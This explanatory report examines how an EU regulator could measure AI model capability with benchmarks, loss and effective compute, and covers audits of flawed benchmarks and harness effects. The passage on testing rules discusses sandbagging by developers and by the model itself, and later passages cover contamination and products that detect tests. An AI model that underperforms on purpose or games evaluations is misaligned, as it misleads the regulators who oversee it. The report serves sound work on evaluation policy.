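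The study concluded that the method was robust enough for all practical purposes. The results support this for ranking models, but a regulator needs to know which side of the threshold a model is on, and that is much less certain for models near it. A random error of 2.5 points in each test gives the combined score a standard deviation of about 0.13. Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above the threshold and Mistral Large is 0.05 below it, so errors of that size would often move either one across. Mistral Large would reach 0.99 with three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. A regulator could also treat a band around the threshold as undecided and retest the models inside it.

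The tests that removed models give little evidence about future models, because the remaining models came from the same period as those removed. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method of evaluation, argue that factor analysis and principal component analysis give unstable results when the set of models changes. If every model has a skill, or none does, scores on it do not vary, so the analysis cannot detect it. They point out that earlier studies of language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests. Their alternative, published in *Nature* in 2026, defines 18 abilities in advance and rates each test question by how much of each ability it demands. That scale would stay the same as models changed, but it would give a regulator 18 numbers instead of one, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh them.

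### Testing rules and sandbagging

Developers might run the tests themselves, so Hobbhahn and colleagues specify how. On the four question-and-answer tests, the model gets no worked examples, reasons step by step and runs at a temperature of 1 (a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words). Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the others. In the two tests where the model acts as an agent, it gets a command line, a Python tool and a file-editing tool. The regulator could supply ready-made code in Inspect, the UK government's testing framework. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't specify how many tokens a model may write, which was the setting that ruined DeepSeek-R1's result. A developer could therefore lower a reasoning model's score by allowing it fewer tokens.

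Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer might cheat, by training a model to do badly on the tests or by testing a capable model in a way that hides what it can do. They expect concern for reputation to discourage both, since customers see these scores. They would also ban training on the test questions, relying on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the developer's stated method, the regulator's score would count.

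Reputation is a weak safeguard near the threshold, where a developer needs to lower its model's score by only a point or two to get under it. Even when the score is further above the threshold, a developer could advertise the results from its most elaborate set-up and submit lower ones obtained under the official rules. The regulator's power to rerun the tests is a much stronger safeguard, provided that it can use the same model with the same settings. A rerun deals with poor testing, but not with a model that its developer has trained to do badly, because the model would get the same low score again. None of these measures addresses sandbagging by the model itself.

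The study includes the option of keeping some test questions hidden. A model trained to fail particular public questions would do better on the hidden ones, and the gap would reveal the training. This check would miss a model weakened across a whole subject, but that kind of damage is harder to conceal from paying customers.

The tiered version makes cheating easier. Under the full formula, o3-mini could score zero on MMLU-Pro and still reach 1.05, above the threshold. Under the tiered version, it would only have to lower its MMLU-Pro score by 15 points, to 64%, to be exempt from every other test. A regulator could fix this at little expense by requiring all four question-and-answer tests for every model and using the tiers only to spare weaker models the agent tests.

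### Upkeep, and the basket in late 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and having a group of experts from several disciplines advise on which tests to use. The threshold would rise with the leading models, so older models would lose their status. Their own reference model, GPT-4o, was out of date before publication. They had used it as the reference for February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. If o1-preview had been the reference, only o3-mini would also have passed.

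Each revision needs a nearly complete table of models and scores, and public results don't provide one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is 76.7% empty. A regulator would therefore have to run most of the tests itself. The study suggests that a test is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 per model, so six tests within that limit on 33 models would cost at most about $200,000, plus staff time. The regulator may need fewer models, since Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same predictions from 12 carefully chosen models as from 47. Old commercial models are a bigger difficulty, since nobody can run a new test on a model that its owner has withdrawn.

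A regulator would drop a test once the three most capable models scored within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, usually 100%. This rule is too lenient. In the trial, the best three scores on HumanEval were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the test would have stayed in the basket even though the authors thought it had plausibly stopped distinguishing between the leading models. Mislabelled questions can keep even an excellent model from reaching 100%. The regulator may lower the ceiling to allow for this, but must rely on judgement to do so.

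Keeping a saturated test can also distort the formula. If the regulator recalculated the weights using only recent strong models, their HumanEval scores would be close together, and standardising would magnify the small differences between them. If the spread fell from about 24 points to 2 while the test kept its share of the first component, its weight would rise from 1.98 to about 23. One of its 164 problems would then change the formula's result by 0.14, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

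The basket itself has six tests, because the study would add small subsets of two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering), to the four in the trial. By October 2026 most of it needs replacing:

- HumanEval was probably saturated by May 2025, in the authors' own judgement.
- MATH level 5 had little room left once o3-mini scored 95.2%, which happened in the trial itself.
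- MMLU-Pro was already "almost saturated", the authors suspected, when testers used elaborate prompts.
- GPQA Diamond lasted longer. GPT-4o scored 43.9% in the trial, but Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys.
- SWE-bench Verified has lost the confidence of OpenAI, which said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.
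- MLE-bench may still separate the leading models, but the trial did not include it.

The four-test formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, and as the leading models approach it, the differences between their scores disappear. Revising the basket every six months would have dealt with these problems one at a time, but it would have changed almost the whole basket within two years. Successive editions, like successive reference recipes, would need an overlap, so the regulator would have to run some models on both.

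### From the score to effective compute

The combined score contains no compute figure. Ruan and colleagues supply the missing step. Like the *Rosetta Stone* paper, they assume a straight line between the score and the logarithm of compute. They fit it to a reference family, meaning models of several sizes that a developer trained by the same method, and read it backwards:

log E = (score − b) / w

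Here w is the slope of the line, b is its intercept and E is the effective compute of the model under test. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as the reference family and expressed other models' capabilities in "Llama-2 FLOPs". A regulator would have to know the training compute of every model in the reference family and run them all on the same basket of benchmarks under the same rules.

The trial almost contains what is needed, since it includes Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which scored −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52. If Meta trained all three on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, the 6 × N × D formula gives training compute of 7.5 × 10^23, 6.6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The score rises by 1.36 for each tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the largest, but by only 0.72 between the two larger models.

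For GPT-4o, the two slopes give an effective compute of about 8 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which differ by a factor of two. For o3-mini, they give 3 × 10^27 and 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, which differ by a factor of about 50 because its score is so far above that of the largest Llama model. The smallest model's result also looks unreliable. It scored 10.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so its tests probably went wrong, which would make the steeper slope too steep. Before using the score to measure effective compute, a regulator would need to test the reference family carefully and include larger models in it.

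A straight line also can't be right near the maximum score of 4.90, which no amount of compute can exceed. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index handles this better. Ruan and colleagues note that their method also ignores contamination and assumes that every model in a family is equally efficient. In their data, Microsoft's Phi models looked exceptionally efficient, probably because the compute count left out what other models had used to write Phi's training text.

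### What the Commission has done with it

The study carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. When the Joint Research Centre announced the six studies in October 2025, it said only that the findings were "expected to inform" work under the AI Act. A year later there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted the basket, revised it or formally rejected it. The presumption based on 10^25 FLOP still applies, although Article 51 of the Act also allows the use of benchmarks. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

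The closest body to the proposed expert group is the Act's Scientific Panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and had first met by 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Its announced role is to support enforcement, so choosing benchmarks would be an additional task. On the schedule that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended, a basket published in October 2025 would have been revised in April 2026 and would be due for a second revision this month.

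## Keeping test data secret, correct and hard enough

A regulator who revises a basket of benchmarks every six months needs sound tests, but recent audits have found serious faults in several of the best-known ones. Text for measuring loss is easier to renew, because people publish new text every day. But measuring loss requires more access to the model than running a benchmark does, and the loss may not reflect what the model can do after reasoning training.

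### Loss when models split text differently

Each developer has its own tokeniser, a program that splits text into tokens, and loss is usually averaged per token. If one tokeniser cuts a passage into fewer, longer tokens than another, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss is higher even when the model predicts the whole passage equally well. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text, adds that a model with a larger vocabulary (its set of possible tokens) tends to have a higher loss per token because it spreads its probability over more tokens.

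Bits per byte solves most of this problem by averaging over a unit that every model shares. The tester adds up the loss over the whole text, converts it to bits by dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and divides by the number of bytes, which in plain English text is about one per character:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Suppose a passage is 9,000 bytes long. Model A splits it into 2,000 tokens and has a loss of 2.60 nats per token. Model B splits it into 1,900 tokens and has a loss of 2.70. B predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 5,130 nats (0.822 bits per byte) and A's is 5,200 (0.834 bits per byte). An official who looked up the losses per token on the earlier invented reference curve would credit A with an effective compute of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and B with only 2.9 × 10^24.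 If the reference method uses A's tokeniser, the correct figure for B is about 1.5 × 10^25.

The calculation needs no new software because the open-source testing program lm-eval already reports bits per byte (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024).

Bits per byte is not completely neutral, though many papers describe it that way. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists several of these papers and demonstrates the bias by comparing untrained models on the same text. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives them almost equal probability, so its loss is about 15.6 bits per token. It scores 3.5 bits per byte if its tokens average 4.5 bytes, but 2.6 if they average 6 bytes. *Paloma* identifies a smaller bias. A model may give some probability to "unhappy" as one token and some to "un" followed by "happy", but the test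 counts only the version that the tokeniser produces.

For these reasons *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that such comparisons are valid only between models with the same tokeniser and vocabulary. That is good advice for researchers testing a new network design, who might otherwise credit the design with a gain that came from the tokeniser. It matters less for effective compute, which is supposed to include every improvement in the developer's method. A regulator also couldn't impose one vocabulary on finished commercial models.

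### What an auditor has to see

To calculate the loss, an auditor needs the model's probability for every token of the test text. A service that shows probabilities only for the model's own answers doesn't provide these, and one that lists only the few most likely next tokens sometimes leaves out the actual token. The missing tokens are the unlikely ones, which each add the most to the loss. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2 to the total loss, more than three times the average per token in the example.

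An auditor with the weights can calculate the probabilities without the developer's help. Otherwise, the developer has to score the text on its own machines, so the auditor has to reveal the text to it. A dishonest developer that receives the whole text at once could also report inflated probabilities. The auditor can prevent this by revealing the text one token at a time and requiring the probabilities of all possible next tokens before revealing each one. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the developer can't inflate them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of a million tokens would produce 50 billion numbers, which is inconvenient but feasible.

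To measure loss, the auditor also needs the base model, meaning the model as it is at the end of pre-training. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models which predict text better also score higher on benchmarks, but it tested only base models, because fine-tuned ones are no longer good general predictors of text. Companies often sell only the fine-tuned version, so an official measurement would require a legal right of access to a base model that the developer may never release.

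### Why the text must be newer than the model

Models are worse at predicting text written after their training data ends. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 on BBC News articles by date. The two did about equally well on articles from October 2017 to January 2020, a period covered by both models' training data. LLaMA did much worse on later articles, while Llama 2 remained steady until its training data ended in September 2022 and then declined sharply.

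The paper treats this as confirmation that test data often overlap with training data. Another explanation is that news after 2020 was about events that weren't in LLaMA's training data. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would make it unfair to compare one model's loss on text from its training period with another model's loss on later text.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) comes closest to a public test that avoids this. It scores base models by how well they compress newly published text, and reports results for 80 models on 14 categories of text. A model that predicts a text better needs fewer bits to encode it, so measuring compression is equivalent to measuring prediction. But recent text gives little protection if the developer is still training the model. An official tester should have the developer record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, and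 only then start collecting text.

Fresh text can make new models look stronger than they are. The reference models stop learning on a fixed date, so their losses rise as each new batch of text gets further from anything they have read. If this added 0.02 to every loss on the invented curve, a new model with a loss of 2.596 would appear to have an effective compute of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^25. Whoever maintains the reference could retrain the smaller reference models on recent data, but would then have to show that the newer data were not also better in some other way.

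### Loss after reasoning training

If models differ only in scale, their loss is a good guide to what they can do later. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of ten sizes on records of games between humans, with 11 compute budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and then tested them on puzzles. At each budget, the model size with the lowest loss was close to the size that solved the most puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training stayed ahead after fine-tuning on puzzle solutions. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the same holds for commercial models, because the task was narrow and the largest budget was about 1/150,000 of the EU threshold.

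The case is weaker when developers use different data or different kinds of post-training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises research in which base models often caught up with their reasoning-trained versions when both could make many attempts at each problem. This suggests that reasoning training mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce occasionally. The final result depends on both the base model's loss and what researchers call its coverage, which is how many good answers it can produce at all. Two models with equal loss could therefore gain different amounts from the same reasoning training.

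A model's loss can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) added ordinary pre-training text to reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Loss on held-out text fell in all eight configurations, but reasoning scores usually fell too. In one configuration, loss fell from 2.570 to 2.542, equivalent to 45% more compute on the invented curve. A developer who left out the extra text would usually have a model that reasons better but has lower effective compute.

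A loss-based measure should therefore apply only to the base model. For later stages of development, a regulator needs benchmarks, but their questions and answer keys have problems of their own.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, one of the six tests in the Commission study's basket, contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the repair. It passes if its repair satisfies the project's own tests, which it can't see. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems.

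That review missed many flaws. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description did not mention, such as a function with a specific name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

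This comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the 362 easier problems, some of which may have tests that accept wrong repairs.

The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. In some cases, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. If remembered details explain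 all 31, they account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the full set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken.

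Broken tasks do not always lower scores. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the main fault the engineers found was tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. A regulator therefore can't correct for the errors by lowering the pass mark in proportion to the number of broken tasks.

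OpenAI competes on these tests and audited them when its own scores had stopped rising or were already high, which is a reason for caution about its timing and recommendations. But the examples in the first audit are public, so others can check them. Both test sets came from public code repositories, which developers also train models on. OpenAI now prefers tests that experts write privately, like FrontierMath.

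### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, is at research level. Keeping the problems private protects them from contamination, but it also leaves few people able to notice mistakes.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the proportion with errors rose to 42%. According to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's 12 June release corrected 135 problems and removed 12. This left 338 problems, of which 43 are in Tier 4 and 12 are public.

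An official test with such errors would have given wrong results for more than a year. How hard the errors are to fix depends on where they are. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it found problems with two Tier 4 questions in January 2026. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' old answers. If the question itself is wrong, the testers have to run every model again.

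Tier 4, the hardest tier, remained useful for about 14 months in total, and its corrected version for about three. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro had set a record of 13% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98% on the corrected version for *GPT-6 Astra*, which matches 40 right answers on the 41 private problems. By 12 September, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

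Strong models helped find the mistakes in the test data, so a test becomes easier to correct at about the time it stops distinguishing between the best models, which is awkward for a regulator.

### Who owned the questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the funding. After criticism, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

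In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Another participant urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer objected that Epoch AI had made muddled statements about the held-out set, which one of its people had described as if it already existed. He wanted to see how OpenAI's model did on problems that nobody at the company had seen.

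Epoch AI later published that comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1 to 3 the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large advantage from access, especially on Tier 4. But OpenAI lacked solutions to only 53 of the Tier 1 to 3 problems, so the difference on those tiers is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and a real advantage of 10 points is still possible.

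Even without cheating, OpenAI had an advantage because it could study the questions, look for mistakes and see what kind of mathematics they tested, while Google and Anthropic could not. If a regulator relied on such a test, one of the companies it was judging would own the test.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small two-dimensional games with no instructions. The model has to discover the rules by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. A program called a harness passes each screen to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

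*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) challenges GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores under the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

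ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

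| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

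With the same weights and games, Astra scored 34 points higher under a harness with the developer's memory features and no reasoning than under the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting that developers advertise.

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair comparison between companies, and the other harness a measure of what a model can do with the features built for it. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would need the result from the other harness, because users get those features too. Measuring effective compute requires testing the reference model and the new model in the same way, because otherwise better software would look like more training compute. Journalists have already made this mistake in many reports, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard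 harness. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done so.

The table also shows roughly what official testing would cost. ARC Prize's published policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. Even the cheapest run cost about 17 times the Commission study's suggested limit per model.

### Public, secret and rotating sets

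ARC Prize uses nearly every kind of test set at once. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes public training tasks, 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models and 120 private tasks for the prize competition. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the company's servers. It requires companies not to retain the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Only a few trusted people can see the private tasks, which stay secret because nobody sends them to outside companies. A regulator could keep its questions that secret only by running models on its own machines.

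| Kind of set | Leakage | Repeatability | Developer's chance to contest a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | High, as with SWE-bench Verified | Anyone can rerun it | Good, since the developer can examine every question |
| Secret and fixed | Low at first, rising each time a company's server receives the questions | Only the custodian can rerun it | Poor, unless someone independent can inspect the questions |
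| Rotating | Low for the current edition | Good within an edition, poor between editions unless they overlap | Delayed until the custodian publishes the old edition |

Leaks from a secret set are hard to detect. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This works for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so models should do better on the semi-private games even without a leak, and a leak would widen the gap. A custodian therefore has to know the relative difficulty of the two sets before anyone has had a chance to cheat.

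Another way to prevent leaks is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Greg Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. The test has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, though someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can train on it, so that problem no longer gives a fair comparison. Weaker models will probably score zero, so the set can't be used to place them on a reference curve.

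A small public sample run by the same software as the secret test is enough for developers to dispute the test procedure. OpenAI needed only the public games to show that the ARC-AGI-3 harness held its model back. Disputes about answer keys require access to the questions themselves. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified because every question was public, but a company that failed a secret test by two questions could not show that three of the official answers were wrong. A custodian could let independent experts examine disputed questions in confidence, keep every model's answers for regrading, and publish each edition after replacing it. ARC Prize already has an academic panel, which reviews its methods but not individual results.

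## How energy labels, export-control formulas and MLPerf are kept up to date

Regulators outside AI have rated products against a reference for decades, and have had to revise the ratings as the products improved. Three ratings have long enough histories to be useful: the EU's energy labels, the formulas the United States uses to decide which computers and chips need an export licence, and MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training hardware.

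### The reference curve for refrigerators

An EU energy label grades an appliance from A to G. For refrigerators, the grade depends on the Energy Efficiency Index (EEI), which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019) defines as a ratio, written as a percentage:

EEI = AE / SAE

AE is the appliance's annual electricity consumption. A laboratory measures daily consumption at room temperatures of 16 °C and 32 °C, averages the two figures and multiplies by 365. The average temperature of 24 °C is fairly warm for a home, which partly allows for the warm food people put in their refrigerators.

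SAE, the standard annual consumption, is the reference. For a freestanding refrigerator with one fresh-food compartment of V litres, it comes to

SAE = 75 + 0.12 × V kWh a year

A 300-litre refrigerator therefore has a reference consumption of 111 kWh a year. Suppose the laboratory measures 0.18 kWh a day at 16 °C and 0.36 kWh a day at 32 °C. The average is 0.27 kWh a day, or about 98.6 kWh a year. The index is 98.6 / 111 = 89%, which puts the refrigerator in class E.

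| Class | Highest index | Highest consumption of a 300-litre refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 45.5 kWh |
| B | 51% | 56.6 kWh |
| C | 64% | 71.0 kWh |
| D | 80% | 88.8 kWh |
| E | 100% | 111.0 kWh |
| F | 125% | 138.8 kWh |
| G | No limit | No limit |

(As first published, the regulation ended class A at 41 and began class B above 42, so a refrigerator with an index of 41.5 had no class.)

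The formula for a refrigerator's standard annual energy consumption (SAE) is an official reference curve. The SAE of 111 kWh corresponds to effective compute, the measured 98.6 kWh to actual training compute, and their ratio, 1.13, to the compute multiplier. A class A refrigerator has a multiplier of at least 2.4.

Appliances with several compartments need a longer formula:

SAE = C × D × the sum, over all compartments, of A × B × (Vc / V) × (N + V × r × M)

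Vc is the volume of one compartment and V the total. N, M and r depend on how cold the compartment is. C is an allowance for combining cold and frozen compartments, D for extra doors, A for automatic defrosting and B for building the appliance into a kitchen unit. In a freestanding fridge-freezer with 200 litres for fresh food, 100 litres for frozen food, two doors and a freezer that defrosts itself, the fresh-food part contributes 74 kWh and the freezer 85.3 kWh. C is about 1.53 and D is 1, so the reference consumption is 243 kWh, more than twice that of the plain 300-litre refrigerator.

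Without automatic defrosting, the reference would be 231 kWh. An appliance that uses 187 kWh a year is therefore in class D if it defrosts itself and in class E if it doesn't. An AI regulator would face similar requests for allowances. A developer whose model also handles images or many languages could argue that it used compute for abilities that a test of English prose doesn't measure.

The grade also doesn't show how much electricity an appliance uses. A 100-litre refrigerator in class D uses at most 70 kWh a year, while a 300-litre one in class C may use 71 kWh. The label therefore gives the annual consumption as well. An AI regulator would similarly need both a model's multiplier and its effective compute, because a small model trained by an excellent method has a high multiplier but may have little effective compute.

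### Resetting the grades

A 2010 EU directive allowed three extra grades, A+, A++ and A+++, as products improved. By 2017, several product groups had models only or mostly in the top classes, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) required a return to the A–G scale. The new labels for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and electronic displays appeared in shops on 1 March 2021, and those for lamps on 1 September. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), products that had been A+++ might now be B or C. Old and new labels are rarely comparable, because the test and calculation methods often changed along with the grades. The older refrigerator label already used a ratio to standard consumption, as *Method for calculating the Energy Efficiency Index* shows, and the new label kept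 the reference curve.

Article 11 of the 2017 regulation sets out how to keep the new scale useful:

- When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must expect no product to be in class A, and it must estimate that at least ten years will pass before most models are.
- If it expects technology to develop faster than usual, it must leave both A and B empty.
- It must review the label once it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B together, provided that further technical progress is likely.
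- It then has 36 months to finish a study and present the results, with a draft of new rules where appropriate.

Manufacturers respond to a label by making more efficient products and dropping less efficient ones, so a successful label becomes outdated sooner. The Commission's 2026 report cites an International Energy Agency estimate that standards and labels together double or triple the underlying rate of improvement in new models.

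The ten-year forecast underestimated how fast some products would improve and overestimated others. Within six years of the review, 90% of the washing-machine models in the EU's product registry had reached class A. Displays improved more slowly than the Commission had expected, and 25% of them are in class G. Refrigerators, lamps, televisions and dishwashers have largely developed as intended. Detecting a trigger takes extra work because it depends on units sold, and the registry contains no sales figures.

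The energy labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and later ones have tended to take longer. The Commission was due to rescale the labels for ovens, home ventilation, air conditioners, professional refrigerated cabinets and local space heaters by August 2023, but all five were still in preparation in June 2026. Maintaining the registry has also cost more than planned, at €1.9 million in 2024 against an expected €300,000 a year.

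When a new energy label scale is introduced, manufacturers supply both the old and new labels for four months, as they did for tumble dryers from March to June 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Shops then have 14 working days to change the labels on display. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops sell products with the old label for another 12 months, which would help them clear their stock.

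### Wrong declarations and unrealistic tests

Manufacturers rate their own products, except for boilers. If a national authority checks a refrigerator, it tests one unit, whose measured consumption may be up to 10% above the declared figure. If the unit fails, the authority tests three more, and their average must fall within the same margin. If it doesn't, the model and all equivalent models are non-compliant. The margin is only for the authority's measurement error, so manufacturers may not use it to improve their declared figures.

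A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, according to the European Commission. In one EU project, 43% of 265 products tested in laboratories had energy problems beyond the margin. The true rate across the market is probably lower, because the authorities chose products they already suspected. The products came from six groups, which didn't include refrigerators. Between 2017 and the end of 2025, the authorities recorded only 3,147 in-depth inspections, while the registry has about two million models, or roughly 600 for each inspection.

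A product can also behave differently during testing, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Under the refrigerator rules, any model designed to detect a test and perform better in response is non-compliant, whatever its score.

A test can mislead buyers even if nobody cheats. The label for vacuum cleaners, which applied from September 2014, was based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes only bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that the grades would mislead buyers because machines can lose suction and use more energy as they fill with dust, and that the test gave manufacturers no reason to prevent this. A Dyson spokesperson, quoted in EEB's *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018), said the Commission had allowed competitors "to game the system".

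The Commission defended testing with an empty container on the grounds that, in studies by the European standards body, only those tests gave comparable results in different laboratories, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). Dyson answered that laboratories had already compared results from tests with dust and found them reproducible. The General Court had rejected Dyson's case in 2015, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, sent it back in 2017. The Court of Justice held that the law required information on consumption "during use", so the test had to use a partly filled machine and give scientifically valid results. The empty test failed the first condition, so the General Court annulled the label in November 2018 without deciding on the second. It added that the Commission could have proposed a change in the law if no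 valid test with dust existed.

The whole label was annulled because every figure on it depended on the test. In June 2026, more than seven years later, a replacement was still being prepared. The draft tests use a partly filled container, and their results have been relatively close to those of the old tests. This suggests the Commission could have kept the label by accepting a slightly less repeatable test.

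Measuring loss on a base model has the same weakness as testing a vacuum cleaner empty. Testers can repeat the measurement closely, but people rarely use the product in that condition. Whether a court would object depends on the figure's legal purpose. If that purpose were to measure what a model can do for its users, a measure based only on loss would be open to challenge.

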